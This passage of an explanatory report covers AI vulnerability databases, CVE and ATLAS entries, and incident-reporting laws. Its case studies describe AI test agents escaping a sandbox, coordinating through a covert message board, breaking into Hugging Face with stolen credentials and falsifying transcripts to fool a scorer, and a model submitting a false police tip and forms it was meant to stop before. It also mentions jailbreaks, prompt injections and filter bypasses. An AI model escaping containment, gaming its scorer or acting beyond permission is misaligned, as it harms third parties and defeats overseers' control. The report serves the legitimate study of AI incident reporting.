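AVID's *Database* defines "vulnerability" in its own way, as a recurring failure mode, and a "report" as one occurrence of a failure with supporting evidence. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* illustrates this with a vulnerability entry on gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an older language model. One report measures the bias in how the model completes sentences, and another measures it in the stereotypes about professions that the model reproduces.

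Reports come in four types, according to how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- An *issue* rests on one example or a handful.
- An *advisory* is also qualitative but draws on several incidents.
- A *measurement* includes data and a metric.
- A *detection* is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test for being critical.

AVID's grading suits language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. A report that ChatGPT attributed papers to the wrong authors counts only as an issue, while the reports on gender bias count as detections. ATLAS instead grades evidence by how far a technique has progressed from the laboratory to real use. A carefully measured jailbreak that no criminal has tried would rank high in AVID but low in ATLAS.

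The database has 39 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and they show how broadly AVID first used the term. They include attacks on malware detectors, a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, a disputed algorithm for evaluating New York teachers, and the crashes linked to MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody attacked the robot, the teachers' algorithm or the aircraft. Several entries also fit AVID's own definition badly. For example, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona was a single event, and the recurring failure mode would be whatever made the car fail to recognize people crossing the road.

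### The 2026 rebuild

In 2026 AVID stopped adding vulnerabilities. Majumdar explained in *What's New in AVID* that all new submissions would remain reports for now, because the community had no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. AVID still uses a working definition, but it wanted to develop a standard one with practitioners and research organisations.

The pause in new vulnerability records is an honest response to the disagreement. Reports can still describe a jailbreak or a biased answer without anyone classifying it as a vulnerability, so AVID loses little in that respect. But vulnerability records also grouped related reports. If six models share a weakness, AVID now has six reports and no new record that connects them, so someone who wants to know whether a problem is peculiar to one model has to search for the others.

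AVID also narrowed its scope from AI systems of every kind to general-purpose ones. It now covers downloadable generative models, assistants and programming interfaces such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tools developers build with, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar's reason is that many serious failures now happen in the whole system, not in the model alone. His example is a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through an academic writing tool. Older entries remain as legacy records. A specialised spam filter like Proofpoint's would probably fall outside the new scope.

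The third change made AVID's own taxonomy one of several in a library. Every record used to have a place in its Security, Ethics and Performance scheme, but users can now classify the same records by CVSS score, by ATLAS technique or by a scheme of their own. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy captures everything that can go wrong with AI. Security teams use severity scores, policy teams use regulatory categories and engineers use stages of development, and AVID is meant to let them all work from the same evidence.

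This is probably the right choice for a database, because people can agree on what a model did while disagreeing about what to call it. But it makes totals harder to interpret, because the number of "security" failures in AVID depends on which scheme the reader applies, and a record that nobody has mapped to a scheme is left out of that scheme's count.

### One failure in three catalogues

The Proofpoint flaw appears in all three catalogues, so their fields can be compared directly. AVID (2023) published its entry, AVID-2023-V009, on 31 March 2023 under the title "ProofPoint Evasion". The entry briefly describes the attack and assigns the flaw to the Security domain, the subcategory "Adversarial Example" and the deployment stage. It lists the affected artefact's type as "System" and the vulnerability class as "ATLAS Case Study". The developer field is blank, and the deployer field contains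 the product's name instead of a company's.

The AVID entry lists five references: the ATLAS case study, the National Vulnerability Database entry, the researchers' code, and the slides and video of their 2019 talk. It doesn't list Proofpoint's response, so a reader would not learn that Proofpoint disputed the impact or that customers could protect themselves by changing two settings. Proofpoint also said that the scores were used only to detect spam, not to block viruses or other malware, which matters to anyone who reads that the researchers got "malicious emails" through.

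The CVE record links to Proofpoint's advisories, according to *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a page on OpenCVE, which republishes CVE data. The record lists the weakness type as CWE-697, which covers programs that compare two things incorrectly. This is an odd choice, because the attack depended on scores that the filter revealed. The Common Weakness Enumeration may have had no good entry for copying a model.

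| Field | CVE | ATLAS | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2019-20634 | AML.CS0008 | AVID-2023-V009 |
| What the entry describes | A weakness in a product | An attack in five steps | A failure mode |
| Classification | Incorrect comparison (CWE-697) | Tactics including Discovery, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging | Security; adversarial example; deployment stage |
| Proofpoint's product | Affected product | Target | Deployer, with the developer left blank |
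| Attacker | No field | Researchers at Silent Break Security | Researchers, in the description only |
| Severity | CVSS score (3.7 out of 10 in Proofpoint's assessment) | None | None |
| Remedy | Link to the supplier's advice | General mitigations for each technique | None |

The CVE record is the most useful of the three to a Proofpoint customer, who can look up the product and find out what to change. The ATLAS entry would be more useful to the maker of a rival filter, because it describes how to attack any product that reveals its scores. The AVID entry adds little in this case because it mostly repeats the ATLAS description.

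AVID would suit the unfair ranking better than the CVE Program or ATLAS. The CVE Program would probably reject the ranking because it has no security impact, and ATLAS has no tactic for it. AVID could record the model, the groups affected and the size of the difference between them, and could call it a detection if the difference passed a statistical test. For a universal jailbreak, ATLAS would describe the technique and AVID could record how well the jailbreak worked on each model. Neither entry would depend on whether a developer's content rules count as security policy.

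### What fills the two databases

AVID has grown much faster than ATLAS since the rebuild, mainly because it imports records automatically. Its first release, described in Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1*, had 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. People could contribute through an online form or by editing the project's files on GitHub. Early contributors found the form tedious, although Longpre and colleagues counted no more than 19 fields, six of them compulsory. AVID now offers software that drafts a report from a single web address, and other tools that import CVE records, ATLAS case studies and test results.

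The rebuilt database opened with 277 new reports. By late March 2026 it listed 707 reports numbered for that year, out of about 740 in all:

| Kind of report numbered 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with the scanner garak | 511 |
| Copies of CVE records | 93 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections tried on named models | 66 |
| Other flaws in AI products, such as coding agents | 30 |
| Benchmark results from the testing software Inspect | 7 |

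Garak sends a model batches of test prompts, called probes, and measures the answers. Some probes check, for example, whether a model invents software packages or accepts a false statement. The 511 reports cover only six models, with up to 88 probes each, so AVID has in effect split six sets of test results into hundreds of reports. Each report's title gives the model and the probe but not whether the model did badly. The results could help someone choose among those six models, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how many flaws AVID has found.

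The records AVID copied from CVE also need checking. Two reports on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, have identical titles but different CVE numbers, so one title is probably wrong. Another report concerns a flaw in Microsoft accounts that has no evident connection to AI. AVID commits to vetting and curating submissions, but mistakes like these are easy to miss when hundreds of records arrive within weeks.

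The 66 jailbreaks and prompt injections add more to the public record. Most of the reports cover several models and include measurements, information that is often lost in a developer's single-company form. Some of the 30 other reports describe flaws that might be hard to get a CVE ID for. Six describe ways to bypass commercial filters from companies such as Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, and the CVE rules would generally exclude such bypasses. Another describes a prompt injection through a file name in Amazon's code editor Kiro. Microsoft had declined to fix a similar flaw when Tenable reported it in GitHub Copilot Chat.

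ATLAS is smaller because people at MITRE decide which case studies to accept. The security company Trend Micro reported in 2025 that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Trend Micro's own study of data poisoning became a single entry, AML.CS0028, although it had found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online stores of packaged software. Outsiders could alter the contents of 70% of these registries, and 1,453 AI models were open to attack. One ATLAS case study can therefore cover thousands of exposed systems, while AVID may contain 88 reports about one model.

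### Whether developers act on the entries

There is little evidence that either catalogue leads developers to fix flaws. When Proofpoint responded to its flaw, it was answering the CVE entry that NIST published in March 2020. MITRE didn't create the ATLAS collection until that October, and the AVID entry came three years later. The suppliers of products in AVID's 93 copied records had also already gone through the CVE process.

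ATLAS may still influence developers indirectly, through customers who test a model against its techniques before buying or deploying it. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on ready-made tests of this kind, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Alhajjar and colleagues value existing frameworks for documenting how attackers behave. But they also want clear standards for classifying the underlying weaknesses and passing them into ordinary vulnerability management, where someone is responsible for closing each case.

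AVID wants its software to pass information to the teams that build general-purpose AI, so that they record failures as a normal part of development, but it has mostly not achieved this yet. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, AVID publishes the reports it receives but does not coordinate them with other organisations. A researcher who files a jailbreak with AVID therefore still has to write to each affected developer. In the same survey, MITRE's incident scheme shares reports with its members but does not publish them.

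## Incidents and the duty to report them

Reporting to MITRE or AVID is voluntary. Some laws require companies to report AI failures, but they mostly cover incidents, so a company's legal duty can depend on whether a flaw has led to an incident or is only a vulnerability. The word processor in the earlier example was vulnerable from the day a programmer left out the check on font names. An incident would happen only when an attacker used the bug to run code on somebody's computer, and many bugs are never exploited.

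Incidents can also happen without a vulnerability in the CVE sense. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499*, a lawyer reportedly drafted a court motion with Anthropic's Claude and filed it with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. This would not qualify for Anthropic's security bounty because it is a hallucination, but a federal judge received a false document and the lawyer had to apologise.

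Definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The security definition that Bieringer and colleagues use includes events that only potentially jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm", such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Most of the new laws require actual harm. This makes them easier to apply, because actual harm is easier to establish than near harm, but regulators may learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone.

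### Five reporting rules

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national market surveillance authority or, in some cases, the EU's AI Office | Probably not in practice |
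| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, since 11 September |
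| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, since 1 January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

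The AI Act counts four kinds of harm as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act also lists hiring as a high-risk use of AI. The unfair ranking of job applicants, which failed all four tests for a security flaw, could therefore be reportable under Article 73 if the discrimination was unlawful.

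The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* allows a company to file an incomplete report first and complete it later. The company must also investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is nearly the reverse of the usual priority in security, where the supplier tries to patch a flaw as quickly as possible. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the Act requires companies to report an incident's harm and impact but not any security cause. The OECD's incident format has the same gap.

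Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so probably no one has to report under it yet. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the article by August 2025 but published a draft that September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns.

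A different part of the AI Act covers the models behind products like ChatGPT. Article 55 requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

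The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, is the only one of the five rules that requires reports of vulnerabilities. The requirement applies only to actively exploited vulnerabilities, which the Act defines using a version of the attacker test. There must be reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Someone who finds a dangerous bug before any attacker does can therefore still use the ordinary voluntary process.

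SB 53 covers companies that train the largest models, and it defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two others are deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from the developer losing control of the model. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

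The report can be short. According to the statute text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, but only those that meet the same narrow definition.

### Records compiled from public reports

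Two public collections record incidents whether or not the law requires a report. The AI Incident Database is modeled on the CVE list, and its human editors build entries from news stories and other public sources. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also collects public reports. In June 2025 Bieringer and colleagues counted over 1,000 entries in the database and over 4,500 in the monitor. The two projects collect and group reports differently, so the gap between these counts doesn't measure how much the database misses.

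The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can record a case before anyone has proved the cause. They keep a separate list of "issues", which are harms that have yet to occur or be detected, and plan to align this category with what the OECD calls hazards.

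Even with this broad definition, some harms are hard to record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe three difficulties in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Two of them, dating incidents and counting them, arise in a case from the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the problem began, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The editors also have to decide whether to record one incident or one for each family.

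The second difficulty is repetition. Even a very rare error by a chatbot with millions of users may harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database calls these "variants" of a known incident. The third difficulty is harm to society as a whole. For example, a recommendation system can reinforce inequality even if no one person can show an injury. A CVE record avoids most of these problems because it describes a flaw once, however many people the flaw affects.

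Companies are not obliged to report anything to either collection, and an event that nobody makes public is unlikely to appear in either. The European Commission wants its reporting system to align with the OECD's work, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That could make the two sets of data easier to compare, although regulators will hold reports that the public never sees.

### The Hugging Face break-in

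On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access.

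According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated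 scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

This was a security breach for Hugging Face, because an intruder used other people's credentials to copy private data. It was also a safety failure for OpenAI, because its models had pursued a test score by means nobody had authorised. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also spoke of safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

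OpenAI had already missed a chance to recognise the safety failure. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weak points they knew about and reported the vulnerability to its maker, JFrog, the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

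Most of what OpenAI did in early July was a sound response to a software vulnerability. But OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered. The company fixed the software while the behaviour continued. It now acknowledges that what agents do may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, which will specify which teams take part and who may stop a test.

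The parties learned of the problem in different ways. JFrog received reports of the flaws in its software, and one of the flaws became CVE-2026-66384. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data, and told it on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. The public learned this on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

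California did not require a report. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, the news site Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena had found each part of that category uncertain (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

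KQED's explanation was that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a practice target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack another company, so the exclusion probably does not settle the matter.

It was unclear in July whether the agents had used deception, because public accounts did not cover whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, 16 days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an OpenAI scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. It is debatable whether fooling a scorer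 counts as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

The requirement of a materially greater catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought a hack with no injuries and limited financial damage was far from mass death or destruction. But OpenAI wrote that its agents' abilities marked "a critical shift in the security landscape", and a company that believes this might have reason to file a report. More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an event to tell whether it qualifies, although reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

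The EU's code of practice fits the event better, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require that a model deceived anyone. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. The argument that the duty applied is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began two months after the incident, so it did not apply. If the incident happened now, JFrog would have to decide whether OpenAI's agents were a malicious actor. The agents used the flaw without OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI had set them to work, and they were trying to pass its test.

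Without a compulsory report, officials had to ask for details. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand from 15 states. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim depends on a duty to report incidents. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

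California is suing OpenAI to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI had published detailed reports and has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

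OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders see over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it set the terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the events in May or how well OpenAI had responded, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Still, their report could not show whether managers had ignored warnings, a question central to California's case.

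### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still loose in OpenAI's own research systems, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model at Anthropic, filled in a form on a police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model indicated it might know something about an unsolved murder.

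Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described this and other cases. In one, a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, but it submitted them.

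The tip had been marked as spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact of such actions minimal. In Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said these cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

It is hard to call this a security breach. The police website worked as intended, since it exists to accept information from strangers. The model didn't need a stolen password, and no attacker had misled it. One could argue that a false tip damages the integrity of police records, but only if integrity means accuracy in general. Anthropic's heading, "unintended model actions", describes the cause without classifying the incident as a safety or security problem.

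The five rules would not have required a report to the police. SB 53 did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived Anthropic to escape its controls. Had the tip gone to a European police force, the deadlines in the EU rules would have mattered only if it had led to serious harm. The AI Incident Database could accept the case as a near harm, since detectives might have wasted time on the tip or raised a family's hopes.

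An extra rule about false police reports would not necessarily have led to a faster warning, because most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. SB 53, for example, allows 15 days from discovery. A company that rarely checks its records can therefore notify people months after an event and still meet the deadline. Late discovery was also a problem outside the Philadelphia case. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic's earliest known security incident of this kind happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test transcripts until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

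A deadline that started when the incident occurred would encourage companies to look for incidents sooner, but would also punish them for ones that reasonable monitoring could have missed. In the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic had chosen to let a model act on live websites. A model that invents tasks for random web pages will eventually find a form that matters to someone, so it was reasonable to expect close monitoring. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

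### The suits over harm to users

The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on its users allege harms that involved no attacker or intrusion. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the product's dangers. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

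These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Cause is also harder to establish than in the Hugging Face case, where investigators could follow the agents' actions in logs. A person who dies after months of conversations with a chatbot may have been ill before they began, and readers may disagree about whether the conversations were supportive or harmful.

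The states present the problem mainly as a consumer protection failure, arguing that OpenAI told people, especially children and their parents, that the product was safe when it was not. They therefore do not have to decide whether a harmful answer is a vulnerability, a flaw or an incident. However, the information comes out through a lawsuit, often long after the harm and only as far as the court's procedures allow.

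SB 53 would probably not require a report even if every allegation were true. Its loss-of-control category covers a death, but a chatbot that agrees too readily with a troubled user has not clearly escaped anyone's control. The catastrophic-risk category does not apply either, because the 50 deaths or serious injuries must arise from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations might therefore not meet the threshold, while an agent that caused 60 deaths by disabling a hospital's power supply could.

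The EU's code of practice is broader and covers deaths and serious harm to health, including mental health. A developer that learned its model was involved in a user's suicide could therefore have ten days to tell the AI Office. But the developer is the first to judge whether the model was involved, and it may expect a lawsuit if it says yes. The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply in this case, because nobody has exploited anything and the product's security is intact.

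Delusions also fit poorly into reporting forms built around events. California's form asks for the date of the incident, but a user's belief that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to them might grow over several weeks, with no single message that a reviewer would identify as the failure. Paeth and colleagues found the same timing problem in the Dutch benefits scandal. Delusions also raise the problem of repetition, since similar conversations may be happening with many other users. The most informative report might be a count of such conversations over a month, but none of the five rules requires one.

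If OpenAI's staff did write the warnings that Florida says were suppressed, they had identified a hazard before at least some of the alleged harm occurred. But none of these incident-reporting duties would have required the company to pass the warnings on, because a warning about possible harm to users is not an incident.

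## Who fixes what, and which failures reach no one

No law makes a company pass on a mere warning, so the person who finds a flaw largely determines who hears about it. The table shows how the institutions handle each of the five standard cases, assuming a well-meaning finder reports the flaw before it has hurt anyone.

| | (a) Malicious model file | (b) E-mail leak | (c) Universal jailbreak | (d) Unfair ranking | (e) Overreaching agent |
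|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID? | Yes, for the program that loads the file | Depends on the developer: Microsoft has numbered such a flaw, OpenAI generally would not | Unlikely | No | Doubtful, but more likely if an unsafe default setting is to blame |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if one treats the agent as the attacker |
| AVID | Yes | Yes | Yes, with success rates | Yes, perhaps as a detection | Yes, as an issue |
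| Developer's channel | Security | Security or safety | Anthropic's jailbreak programmes, OpenAI's private campaigns or Google's feedback function | Ordinary feedback at best | OpenAI's safety bounty; uncertain elsewhere |
| What would make a report compulsory | Attackers exploit the flaw (EU) | Attackers exploit the flaw, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the service (EU) | The jailbreak leads to a serious incident | Unlawful discrimination, probably from December 2027 (EU) | Serious harm, such as disruption of critical infrastructure |
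| Who can fix it | The maker of the loading program | The assistant's developer | Each model's developer, separately | The employer, by dropping the model; its developer, in later versions only | The employer, by restricting access; the developer, by retraining |
| Who may never hear of it | People who have already loaded the file | Makers of similar assistants | Developers the finder does not contact | The rejected applicants | Other customers who use the agent |

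Everyone in the last row could act if they knew about the failure. Makers of similar assistants could test their own products for the leak, other customers could limit what their agents can access, and a rejected applicant could challenge the ranking.

### Flaws on a developer's own servers

OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to flaws on its own servers. The usual defence is that customers have no fix to install, but they may still have damage to investigate. A law firm that used the e-mail assistant might want to know that for three months a stranger's e-mail could have extracted its clients' letters, so that it could search its mailboxes for signs of the attack.

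It is less clear what other developers will do. Forkast reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software it develops, maintains or distributes. That scope seems wide enough for Anthropic to assign CVE IDs to flaws in its hosted products, but the CVE rules mostly let the company decide whether to do so.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish flaws that its staff and AI agents find in other people's software than it gives people who report flaws in its own products. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually waits for the supplier's consent before publishing. But it may publish without consent if the supplier cannot be reached, seems unlikely to act or has not acted diligently, and it may also take the matter to a coordinator or a government agency. OpenAI's CVE policy asks people who report flaws in its products to keep them confidential,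 with no matching exceptions. Each policy is defensible on its own, but together they let OpenAI decide that another supplier is too slow without giving people who report flaws to OpenAI an agreed way to decide the same about it.

### Flaws that several developers share

Researchers had trouble getting shared flaws fixed even before the current chatbots. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues told several suppliers of commercial language software about an attack that invisibly changed a text's encoding. They got little response, and most of the suppliers did not fix the problem at the time. FireTail later tested AI assistants with a similar attack, and three of them failed.

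A survey by Longpre and colleagues helps explain why warnings tend to stop at the first recipient. They chose twelve of the most prominently discussed reporting systems, including ones run by AI developers, incident databases and security coordinators. They compared the systems' general features, such as scope and publication rules, and then the individual fields on each reporting form. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of these experts tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found.

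| Reporting system | In scope | Compulsory fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Shares or coordinates? | Public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI rewards) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
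| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
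| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents | All three | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | All three | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the twelve accept anonymous reports, which matters to a researcher who is unsure whether a safe harbour covers testing for jailbreaks. Nine allow public disclosure.

The eight systems that share or coordinate reports include Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A "yes" in that column therefore doesn't guarantee that Google will learn of a jailbreak reported in Claude.

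The number of fields is only a rough guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's seven-field form covers 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database's 19-field form covers nine. Long forms discourage reporters, but short ones can omit what the recipient needs. For example, recipients said they must know whether a reporter has already published a flaw or is about to, since that affects how quickly they have to act, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

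Many researchers did not know that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had these channels. Even fewer AI researchers knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC, which are much better known among software security specialists. According to Longpre and colleagues, this is one reason people post so many jailbreaks on social media.

The survey covered twelve prominent systems rather than a random sample, and its experts came mostly from North America and Europe. The researchers were designing their own reporting system, which gave them an interest in finding fault with existing ones, and some of them work for organisations they surveyed, including CERT/CC and Google. The survey does not cover the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026. But the main finding, that whoever discovers a flaw has to notify each company, does not depend on anyone's opinion of the forms.

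### Harms without an attacker

None of the four developer forms in the survey lists hazards as in scope. The five systems that accept them belong to AVID, Mozilla, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD. These organizations could take a report that a hiring model seems unfair, but they could not retrain the model.

The unfair ranking may go unnoticed. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applications that are nearly identical except for the applicant's ethnic group. The employer has the data to make this comparison but may have no reason to do it.

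Security researchers are unlikely to look for bias either. Piao and colleagues found that academic researchers, like suppliers, tend to concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. They checked papers from four security conferences, so they would have missed fairness work published elsewhere. Even so, a fairness researcher who finds a biased model has few programs like security bounties to report it to.

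Evidence of a flaw can itself be illegal. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping a copy or sending it to the developer, whatever the purpose. The usual advice to attach proof is therefore dangerous here, but if the researcher deletes the image and tells nobody, the flaw remains. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this, although Google has a separate route for reporting illegal content.

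### Faults inherited from a model

The employer may have bought the unfair hiring model from a supplier that downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further on old job applications. The bias could come from the original model or from the added training. If it came from the original, that model's developer can correct the next release, but this doesn't fix the supplier's version or any others derived from the same model. The developer usually has no complete list of these versions.

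Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. According to the CVE Program, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told its July 2026 forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to work out which products contain a vulnerable component. A supplier that knows which version of a component it used can at least look that version up. But further training may weaken a model's inherited flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so each derived model needs its own test.

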